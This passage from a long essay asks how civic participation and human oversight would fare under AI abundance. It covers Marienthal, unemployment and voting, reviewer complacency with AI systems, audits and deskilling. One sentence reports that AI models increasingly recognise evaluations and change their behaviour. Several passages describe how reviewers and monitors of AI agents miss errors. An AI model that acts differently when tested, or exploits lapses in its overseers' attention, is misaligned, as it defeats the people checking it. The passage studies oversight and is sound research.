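The three political scientists surveyed more than 15,000 Americans and interviewed 2,517 of them at length. They wrote in The American Prospect after the 1996 election that free time was unrelated to income and depended on whether people had a job, a working spouse or small children. A shortage of time therefore can't explain why people with family incomes of $15,000 or less were only half as likely as those above $75,000 to contact a government official. Poorer people who volunteered in campaigns also gave four hours a week more than the richest volunteers.

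A job takes up time, but it can teach civic skills and bring requests to take part, for example when a colleague asks someone to join a claimants' group. Not every job does this. Well-educated Americans developed civic skills at work, while blue-collar workers were more likely to practise them in church than in a union, because so few belonged to one. The World Economic Forum's *The key to a vibrant democracy may well lie in your workplace* (2018), written by one of the researchers, describes a study of more than 14,000 workers in 27 countries. People with more say at work were more politically active outside it, which may be partly because outspoken people look for jobs that give them a say.

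Under AI abundance, people would have more time and enough money, but they would lose whatever skills, contacts and invitations their work had given them. A school administrator might lose much more of this than a packer on a night shift. The model doesn't show whether the gain would outweigh the loss, so we have to look at people who have already stopped working.

### An Austrian village with nothing to do

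Marienthal, a village of 1,486 people near Vienna, had grown up around a textile factory that closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. When researchers arrived in late 1931, about three quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (first published in 1933), describes what happened to a village that had been known for its dances, clubs and political arguments.

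The team opened a file on each of the 478 families, took down 62 life histories and asked 80 people to record a day hour by hour. They collected figures from the library, the clubs and the co-operative store. They also hid behind a window and timed people walking down the main street. Researchers were not allowed only to observe, so they also handed out clothes, arranged free visits from doctors and taught a course in dress patterns.

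| What the team counted | Years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans | 1929–31 | Down 49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–30 | Down 60% |
| Social Democratic Party members | 1927–31 | Down 33% |
| Athletic club members | 1927–31 | Down 52% |
| Glee club members | 1927–31 | Down 62% |
| Cycling club members | 1927–31 | No change |
| Cremation society members | 1927–31 | Up 19% |

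Prices don't explain these losses. The library had stopped charging for loans, the clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing, and the newspaper cost unemployed readers four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen but lost only 27 percent of its subscribers. The two organizations in the table that held up offered practical benefits. The cycling club helped with insurance, and the cremation society spared families the cost of a funeral. Voter turnout stayed between 92 and 94 percent, but voting was compulsory.

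Most of the unemployed men couldn't say how they had spent their days. One said of the end of his morning, "In the meantime midday comes around." Another said, "I used to have less time to myself but do more for myself." For comparison, the team published an account of a day in the life of a Vienna metalworker who still had a job. He read the newspaper on the tram, worked until four and spent an hour of his evening at a political party meeting. The women of Marienthal had less free time than the men because they still ran their households, and many said they missed the company at the factory as well as the wages.

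People did keep watching one another. Letters telling the authorities that a neighbour was working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31. Only seven of the 28 accusations were true. Many of the writers had just had their own relief cut or were settling a score. Losing a benefit seems to have led some people to scrutinize their neighbours rather than the office that had cut it.

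The researchers studied only Marienthal and had no similar village with a working factory to compare it with. The club figures start in 1927, so some of the decline may have happened before the factory closed. Part of the decline also came from people moving away, including the factory's office staff, who had made up most of the glee club. Jahoda and colleagues write that the library mainly lost readers, but loans per reader fell by half, as much as total loans did, which would mean the number of readers stayed about the same.

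### Was it the poverty or the idleness?

When the villagers lost their work, their incomes fell to an average of a quarter of normal wages. One seven-year-old missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. The families that coped best had about 34 schillings a month, adjusted for family size, while those the team described as broken had between 19 and 25. If poverty caused the apathy, people with a good income and no job might escape it.

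Jahoda later put more weight on the loss of work itself, arguing that besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a purpose they share with others. The psychologist David Fryer replied that lack of money does most of the harm, because it leaves people unable to plan. In a study of unemployed Australians, money troubles were the strongest predictor of how people felt, but status, a timetable and a shared purpose also mattered.

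That study appears in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four researchers at Google DeepMind. The review also reports that unemployed Europeans don't necessarily see less of their friends and family. When unemployed people do drop out of clubs and organizations, poverty seems largely responsible. This is encouraging for AI abundance, since an income would remove the main obstacle. But people in Marienthal gave up reading library books even though they were free, so an income might not be enough.

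The villagers did respond when someone offered them something useful. About 50 women attended the dress-pattern course, which ran twice a week for two months, and the team extended it because it was popular. An essay competition for young people, on how they saw their future, failed for lack of entries.

### Voting before and after losing a job

The low turnout of unemployed people may not be caused by unemployment itself, because they also tend to be younger, poorer and less educated. Several recent studies address this by comparing the same person's turnout in elections when they had a job and elections when they didn't. This controls for anything permanent about a person, such as their upbringing, but not for changes such as an illness that makes someone lose both their job and their interest in politics.

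Using Swedish registers covering nine elections between 1970 and 2018, Österman and Brännlund (*Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation*, 2023) found that unemployment reduced turnout modestly, mainly among the young. The reduction was smaller for people who had once worked where most of their colleagues voted, which suggests that people can pick up the habit of voting at work and keep it after they leave. In British surveys from 1991 to 2020, *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023) found that unemployment lowered turnout by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or a little over two percentage points at 70 percent turnout.

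In Norway, a master's thesis, *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024), found the opposite. Being unemployed in the month of an election made the same person 2.1 percentage points more likely to vote, even though the gap in turnout between employed and unemployed people was 25 percent in the 2019 local elections. Earlier spells of unemployment had a much smaller effect, which disappeared after two years. Grøtting used monthly employment records and argues that the yearly records in the Swedish study don't show clearly who was out of work on election day. Differences between the two countries may also explain the conflicting results.

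Losing a job therefore seems to move turnout by a few points at most in these three countries, up or down depending on the country or the method. Most of the raw gap in turnout between employed and unemployed people reflects who becomes unemployed. Voting would therefore be unlikely to collapse if work disappeared. But Grøtting suggests that unemployed people may vote because they want the government to help them find work or because they blame it for their situation. People who were comfortable without a job would have neither reason to vote.

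The effect may also depend on how common unemployment is. The University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study* reports Leo Azzollini's finding that past job loss made people 9 percent less likely to vote. The figure was 13 percent where unemployment was low and 6 percent where it was widespread. People who had felt stigmatized were especially likely to withdraw. If hardly anyone worked, not working would carry much less stigma.

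### What people do with a few spare hours

Some people have gained free time without losing their jobs or income. In the American experiment that paid people $1,000 a month, recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, tracked what they did instead, using surveys and phone-app diaries of randomly chosen days. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement.

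An hour or two a week adds up to between 150 and 300 hours over three years, which is plenty of time to follow a public agency, but the same experiment's political results showed that people didn't use it that way. Japan and South Korea have also freed up time by shortening the working week nationwide. The economists Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh compared time diaries from before and after these changes and found that people spent the freed hours on leisure and personal care, such as sleep.

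According to official figures, 31 percent of part-time workers in the United States volunteered in the year to September 2015, compared with 26 percent of full-time workers and 23 percent of unemployed people. Part-time workers may volunteer more because they have free time and still have colleagues. However, many of them are parents whose children's schools ask them to help, so their shorter hours may have little to do with the higher rate.

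### Retirement

Retired people resemble the citizens of an AI-rich economy more closely than unemployed people do, since most have an income without working and nobody expects them to look for a job. In the same American figures, about 24 percent of people aged 65 and over volunteered, slightly below the average for all adults. But those who did gave a median of 94 hours a year, against 52 for volunteers of all ages. Free time seems to let people who already want to volunteer do more, without persuading many others to start. Much of this work is for churches and charities and has little to do with checking on a government.

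There is better evidence that retired people monitor the programme that pays them. In the survey behind the resource model, 24 percent of people in households receiving Social Security, the American state pension, belonged to an organization concerned with it, compared with 2 percent for welfare and zero for food stamps. The AARP, the main association for older Americans, attracts many members with discounts, much as the cycling club in Marienthal kept its members by helping with insurance. The AARP's lobbyists still scrutinize pension policy on its members' behalf. However, pensioners paid into Social Security for decades, so people who had never worked might not defend an AI-funded income in the same way.

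Chan and colleagues compare retirees with several other groups who don't work or don't need to. In most cases, people's wellbeing depended less on whether they had a job than on whether they had chosen their situation and found something to replace what work had given them. More than 90 percent of retired Americans are satisfied with their lives, but the 20 to 30 percent of people who feel forced to retire fare more like the unemployed. Volunteering for just an hour a week measurably benefits older people. Other people's expectations matter too. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, they became more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine had hardly changed.

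In the American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working. If they are typical, many people would keep some kind of job, and the contacts that come with it, as long as one was available. The state could also supply the jobs, as it does for many Gulf citizens. In 2001, most Gulf governments employed more than 60 percent of their countries' working citizens, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. But when Gulf governments cut subsidies after oil prices fell, they often responded to people's objections by restricting civic life.

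The review measures wellbeing and has almost nothing on politics. A contented retiree may be less involved with government than a miserable claimant who spends years fighting an agency. The findings still help in judging who would be able to take part in civic life, because the apathy in Marienthal affected people's interest in politics as much as their mood. One worrying finding is that early retirement causes a measurable decline in memory and other mental abilities, which people need to judge an institution's work.

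### Whom would people freed from work resemble?

Adults who left work with a secure income would probably behave most like retirees. They would vote about as often as before, a minority would put many more hours into public life, and the rest would mostly enjoy their leisure. This depends on the income being large and reliable enough to prevent the poverty of Marienthal, and on people leaving work together or by choice. If AI eliminated one occupation at a time while most people kept their jobs, those who lost theirs would be closer to today's unemployed, with the same stigma and tendency to withdraw from civic life.

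Their children would differ from retirees, who have had a whole career to acquire skills, contacts and the habit of voting. Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff (2017) argue in *Off to a Bad Start* that theories about workplace resources neglect people's stage of life, because political habits form early. The Swedish results support this, since unemployment reduced turnout mainly among the young. None of these studies covers young people who have plenty of money and have never expected to work.

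Schools, churches and clubs could teach some of what jobs teach now, if people joined them. A retired office manager who volunteers at an advice centre already knows how to write to a benefits agency and who to ring when it doesn't reply. A 25-year-old who had never had a job could learn both in a few weeks, but somebody would first have to invite her to volunteer.

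## Why would an official check a system that is almost always right?

Even if most people stopped working, an automated benefits agency would probably keep some human staff to check its AI system's decisions. Citizens watch an agency out of duty, interest or worry about their own claim, but these officials are paid to do it. They may still have little reason to look closely, because almost every decision they review will be correct.

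### What one check is worth

An official can approve a decision at a glance or take the time to check it properly. Leaving pride and conscience aside, a proper check pays the official only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × official's own loss if it gets through > cost of the check

Suppose a system that approves bridge repairs makes one error in 10,000 decisions, and a careful check catches 80 percent of errors. If a missed error costs the official $5,000 in bonuses and promotion, each check is worth 0.0001 × 0.8 × $5,000, or 40 cents, to the official. If the same error costs society $1 million, each check is worth $80 to society. A check that costs $10 in effort and delayed work is therefore worth doing for society but not for the official, who would have to lose more than $125,000 per missed error to justify it. The check is worth even 40 cents to the official only if somebody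 would later find the missed error and trace it back to them.

As the system improves, checking becomes less valuable to society too. If errors are unrelated, a check at one error in 100,000 is worth $8, which is less than it costs, so an official who skips it may be acting sensibly. But an AI system tends to repeat a mistake in similar cases, so an official who notices one misread doctor's letter could uncover the other 1,999. Society gains far more from that first catch than from one corrected claim, though the official may get no extra credit for it.

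AI abundance would probably make losing the job matter less to an official, who would have a secure income anyway. But people who took such jobs without needing the money might care more about doing them well.

### When the other side responds to inspection

The benefits system misreads letters whether or not anyone checks, but a supplier deciding whether to skip the safety tests in its contract to save money will consider how likely an inspection is. Economists call the second situation the inspection game.

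The supplier gains g if it skips the tests and nobody notices, and pays a penalty f if an inspector catches it. If the inspector inspects with probability c, the supplier's average gain from cheating is

(1 − c) × g − c × f

If the supplier never cheated, the inspector would stop bothering to inspect, and the supplier could then cheat safely. If it always cheated, the inspector would always inspect, and cheating would stop paying. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, with inspections just frequent enough that the supplier does equally well by cheating or complying. Setting the average gain to zero gives

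c = g / (g + f)

If a supplier gains $100,000 by cheating and the penalty is $300,000, the inspector inspects 25 percent of the time. If the penalty rises to $900,000, inspection falls to 10 percent. The heavier penalty at first deters the supplier from cheating, so the inspector has less reason to look and inspects less often, until cheating becomes tempting again.

How often the supplier cheats depends on the inspector's payoffs. If an inspection takes $10 worth of effort and catching a cheat earns the inspector $50, the supplier cheats one time in five, whatever the penalty. A reward of $100 would halve the cheating without producing any more inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) states that, in theory, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

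People follow this logic only partly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version of the game for 30 rounds. Some players could steal from each other, while others could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for catching a thief. Thieves gained 5 points per theft and kept them even when caught, so the predicted inspection rate was 5 divided by the penalty. Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 points should have cut inspection from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. Both fell, and theft fell more. Heavier penalties seem to deter theft, but they also make inspectors check less. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that players were slow to learn how to respond to each other.

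AI systems may also behave differently when inspected. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

A minister can't easily tell which inspectors are doing their jobs. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic model of delegated monitoring, the authority sees only how many offenders a monitor catches. A low count could mean that the monitor checks so often that nobody dares to offend, or that the monitor hardly checks at all. If both levels of effort lead to the same count, the monitor earns the same pay either way and will choose the easier one. Monitors who care strongly about stopping offences will choose the harder one, which is a reason to hire them.

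### Better AI, less effort

The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) modelled an organisation that can give a decision to a person or to an AI system. Finding out which option is best takes effort, and the person makes that effort only if it is likely to affect the decision. The more reliable the AI, the less often the person's effort matters and the less effort they make, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes as people falling "asleep at the wheel." An organisation that needs the person's findings may therefore do better with a less reliable AI.

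A more accurate AI could lead to more errors if officials stop checking it. Suppose an official loses $50 for every error that gets through, catches 80 percent of errors by checking, and would pay $3 to avoid each check. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a check saves the official $4 on average, so the official checks, and together they get 98 percent of decisions right. If a better AI is right 95 percent of the time, a check saves only $2, so the official stops checking and accuracy falls to 95 percent. But an AI that is right more than 98 percent of the time does better alone than the official and the first AI did together. It would therefore be a mistake to degrade a system that errs once in 10,000 decisions just to keep its reviewers alert.

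In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system whose accuracy they knew.

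| Help the recruiter had | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| AI that was always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application when they had the weaker AI, but it is much less certain that they made better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a score that also counted their confidence, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

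Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the difference in time. He also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but they overruled it too often. Even the recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15 percent of its advice. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people look less carefully when they expect fewer errors, but it gives little reason to prefer a worse AI.

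### How people review current AI systems

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on it in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their explanation that people have limited attention and direct it elsewhere, especially when busy. Complacency is thus partly a reasonable way to manage a heavy workload, and telling staff to be more careful won't reduce that workload.

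Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. In a study by Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one of these requests showed a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

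Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they could not lose their own files. Still, the result counts against routine human review. If officials caught 5 percent of errors instead of 80, the $10 check in the bridge example would be worth only $5 to society.

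Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests to run commands. Most of these commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. People may check plans more carefully because they know what they want from them, and because plans come up less often than commands.

Other research on AI agents suggests that fatigue is part of the problem. Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar approval requests, sometimes because of a deadline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the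 request showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful user could have missed the danger.

Clearer information can speed up checking without making it much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When they saw the usual list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An official with such a display might be more confident when approving a wrong refusal.

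Small bonuses may not help either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put in the errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already doing their best. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they reported an error let more errors through but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

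Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so an agency might benefit from employing some sceptics. The kind of error mattered even more. People caught 82 percent of simple copying errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so the experiment can't show how people behave when errors are rare.

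Pistillo and colleagues estimate that staff review less than 0.01 percent of the work AI agents do inside leading AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If one incident set off 5,000 flags, staff would need almost two years to read them at that pace, though a company would presumably read faster in an emergency.

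### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to know why British radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour. The task required no difficult judgment, so growing tired of watching was enough to cause errors.

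People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

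The benefits system in the example wrongly refuses two claims in every thousand decisions, so its errors are rarer than the tools were in Wolfe's hardest test. The official also has no description of the fault to look for. The 80 percent catch rate in the first calculation is therefore generous, and a realistic rate would probably fall as the system improved.

### Planting errors

If errors are too rare to hold people's attention, managers can add some. Many airports project recorded images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray pictures of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that regulators in many countries require this, both to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. American clinical laboratories also have to test samples whose results the regulator knows but the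 laboratory doesn't.

Planting errors can make careful checking worth an official's time. If one file in 100 contains a planted error, a careful check catches 80% of them, and each catch earns $1,500, then a careful check earns the official an average of $12 (0.01 × 0.8 × $1,500), which is more than the $10 it costs. Managers can also use planted errors to measure how well officials check without waiting for a real failure, so they no longer have to guess whether a low error count reflects few errors or poor checking.

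Laboratory evidence supports the method. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. This helped them keep finding targets when these became rare again.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies hide flaws, such as a secret way into a program, in their agents' work and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no company that has published such a test of its own reviewers. They warn that the results would probably overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently. Airports have a related problem, since some projected images of weapons look unrealistic and screeners may learn to spot the fakes rather than real weapons.

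A more serious weakness is that managers can plant only errors they have thought of. An official could catch every planted arithmetic mistake for years and still pass the misread letters, because nobody had imagined that handwriting would matter. The agency also has to remove each planted error before it affects a real claimant.

### Making the overseer pay

Another remedy is to make officials personally answerable for errors they let through. A 2000 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues offers some support for this. Students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors if they had to justify their overall performance or accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that over-reliance on automation appears to vary with accountability. But having to explain a decision is much milder than facing a lawsuit or prison, and the students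 had time to check the aid.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. American crash investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided years earlier that Uber was not criminally liable.

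The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A benefits agency could put an official in this position by allowing 30 seconds per file and providing a button marked "approve". The official's approval would then protect the director and the supplier from blame without protecting claimants. Officials who no longer do the work themselves may also lack the skill to spot the error, which makes blaming them even less fair.

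Liability can also push officials towards the wrong decision. If they have to answer for overpayments but not for wrongful refusals, they are safest leaving all 2,000 refusals in place. It makes more sense to put most of the liability on those who can change the system or hire more reviewers, usually the supplier and the agency's leaders. They may respond by testing more, though in the inspection game a heavy fine for the supplier could also lead the regulator to inspect less.

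### Rotation and random audits

Since attention fades, managers can limit how long anyone watches. European rules normally let airport screeners review X-ray images continuously for no more than 20 minutes. Moving people between posts can also stop them from getting too close to those they inspect. In a laboratory bribery game that the economist Klaus Abbink reported in 2004, bribes fell substantially when officials met a new partner every round instead of the same one.

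Rotating reviewers does not solve the problem of errors being rare, because the next reviewer also expects to find nothing. It can also make reviewers less effective, since someone who has handled disability claims for three years is more likely to notice an odd pattern of refusals than someone who has just started.

Agencies could also have people examine a few random cases thoroughly instead of glancing at every one. A $10 check on each of a million claims costs $10 million. For $1 million, the agency could spend $200 on each of 5,000 random files, enough to reread the doctor's letter and call the claimant. At a rate of 2,000 wrong refusals per million claims, about ten of those files would be wrong refusals. Auditors who found several would have a good chance of noticing that the doctors' letters in them were all handwritten.

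Random audits are worse at catching very rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 5,000 will contain no errors about 60 percent of the time. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing more cases where an error would do great harm or where the system's confidence was low, but they still need some purely random cases to find unexpected faults.

Audits can also change how people behave. In a study published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken told some Indonesian villages that government auditors would certainly examine their road projects, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. The share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points. Inspectors can go further by targeting those with a bad record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a scheme in which past behaviour determined how often people were inspected and how large a fine they risked.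 Compliance changed less sharply than theory predicted.

An upcoming audit may lead a supplier to test its AI system more thoroughly, though the audit won't by itself stop the system from misreading handwriting. Someone also has to order the audit and pay for it. A minister who has heard of no errors has little reason to spend $1 million looking for them, and even less if finding them would mean repaying 2,000 claimants just before an election.

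## Can people oversee work they no longer do?

An official reviewing a disability claim can recognize a wrong refusal only if they know what a valid claim looks like. Clerks used to learn this as a by-product of the work they were paid to do, which was deciding thousands of claims. When an AI system takes over such work, people may lose skills they already have, and newcomers may never gain them. Researchers call both deskilling.

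### Training as an investment

People who spend years learning a trade are making an investment. It is worthwhile if

chance of using the skill × extra pay per year × years of use + enjoyment and status > fees + lost wages + effort

Suppose training as a welfare lawyer takes five years and costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages. A qualified lawyer then earns an extra $20,000 a year for 30 years, or $600,000. Leaving aside interest, enjoyment and effort, training pays if the chance of finding such work is better than one in three. At one in five, the student loses $80,000 on average. Students have to guess what AI will be able to do decades from now, so they could stop training for a job well before AI can do it.

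AI abundance would also make studying cheaper. Someone without a job gives up no wages to study, and AI tutors could make fees very low. But five years of study might still take 7,500 hours, and with no extra pay at the end, people would have to find the enjoyment and status alone worth the effort.

Employers face a similar decision about training. Trainees usually pay for their training by doing routine work for less than it is worth. Law firms can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $150,000 a year in salary and senior lawyers' time, and brings in $180,000. If AI takes over half of that work, the trainee brings in $90,000 and the firm loses $60,000 a year. The firm could hope to earn this back later, but a rival may hire the trainee first.

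In *Training in the Age of AI*, the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo work out when training survives AI's takeover of beginners' tasks. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above about 2.72 (the constant e), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. So if AI alone could do $100,000 worth of legal work a year, a fully trained lawyer using AI would have to produce more than about $272,000 worth. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may collapse. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between AI taking over beginners' tasks and AI making trained people more productive. Under AI abundance, most experts would add little to what AI could do alone, so the ratio would be close to 1.

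Automation could damage training even if beginners keep their jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy where beginners learn from whichever expert they work beside. When machines do more of the routine work, the best experts need fewer beginners, so more beginners learn from less able experts. Output rises at first, but skill spreads more slowly. Skill spreads faster if AI instead lets each top expert take on more beginners.

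Hiring in 2026 fits these worries. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that in May, entry-level job postings on Indeed were 7.5 percent lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 percent higher. Employers may have had other reasons for advertising fewer entry-level jobs, and job postings don't show how much anyone learns.

### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.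 The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, less often than before the clinics introduced it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, though the drop in unaided detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, perhaps because those earlier rates were unusually high by chance. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous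 kind, about as often as before.

Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill after an average of 27.6 years' experience. The doctors may still have known how to look but concentrated less when the AI was off. If so, they could recover quickly.

According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a 2018 study found that accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

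Pilots have also worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next, and only one completed the navigation task without a significant error. When the researchers made the altimeter lag, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

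Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they can't show that the pilots' skills had declined. But they describe a 1971 experiment that did measure a decline. Newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Afterward, their hand-eye skills were mostly intact, but their memory for procedures was much worse.

Other studies found that pilots' hand-flying skills suffer too. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots use a lot of automation, but they also make fewer flights, so automation is only part of the explanation.

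For an AI-run agency, the loss of mental skills matters most, because its overseers will seldom need manual skills but will need to work out why a system has gone wrong.

### Learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so even experienced programmers can learn less when they use AI.

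Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code scored 39 percent on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65 percent. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more eager to learn. The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody's job depended on knowing the library.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect in a larger group. Of 354 people solving fraction problems, 191 had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. They did worse than the others on later problems without it, and gave up more readily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't.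 This evidence is weaker, because people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews other trials, which point in both directions.

| What people did with AI | Participants in the trial | Result without AI, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Practised school mathematics with a chatbot that gave answers | About 1,000 | Exam scores 17% lower |
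| Practised with a version that gave hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Wrote essays | 117 | Better essays with AI, but no detectable difference in what they had learned |
| Studied with an unrestricted chatbot | 120 | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Studied with an AI assistant, then took a supervised test | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting a week |

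In the last trial, the people who gained most had used the assistant to explain ideas. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it.

AI tutors could make learning cheaper if they leave the hard part to the student. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned about algorithms with one of three AI tools. The group that improved most used a tutor that withheld complete solutions and had students write, run and correct their own programs. However, each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers were testing their own product. The material also had known right answers. A tutor can teach benefits law this way, but it may be less able to teach what an experienced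 clerk knows about odd cases that nobody has written down. It also can't help people who see no reason to learn.

### Skill without a salary

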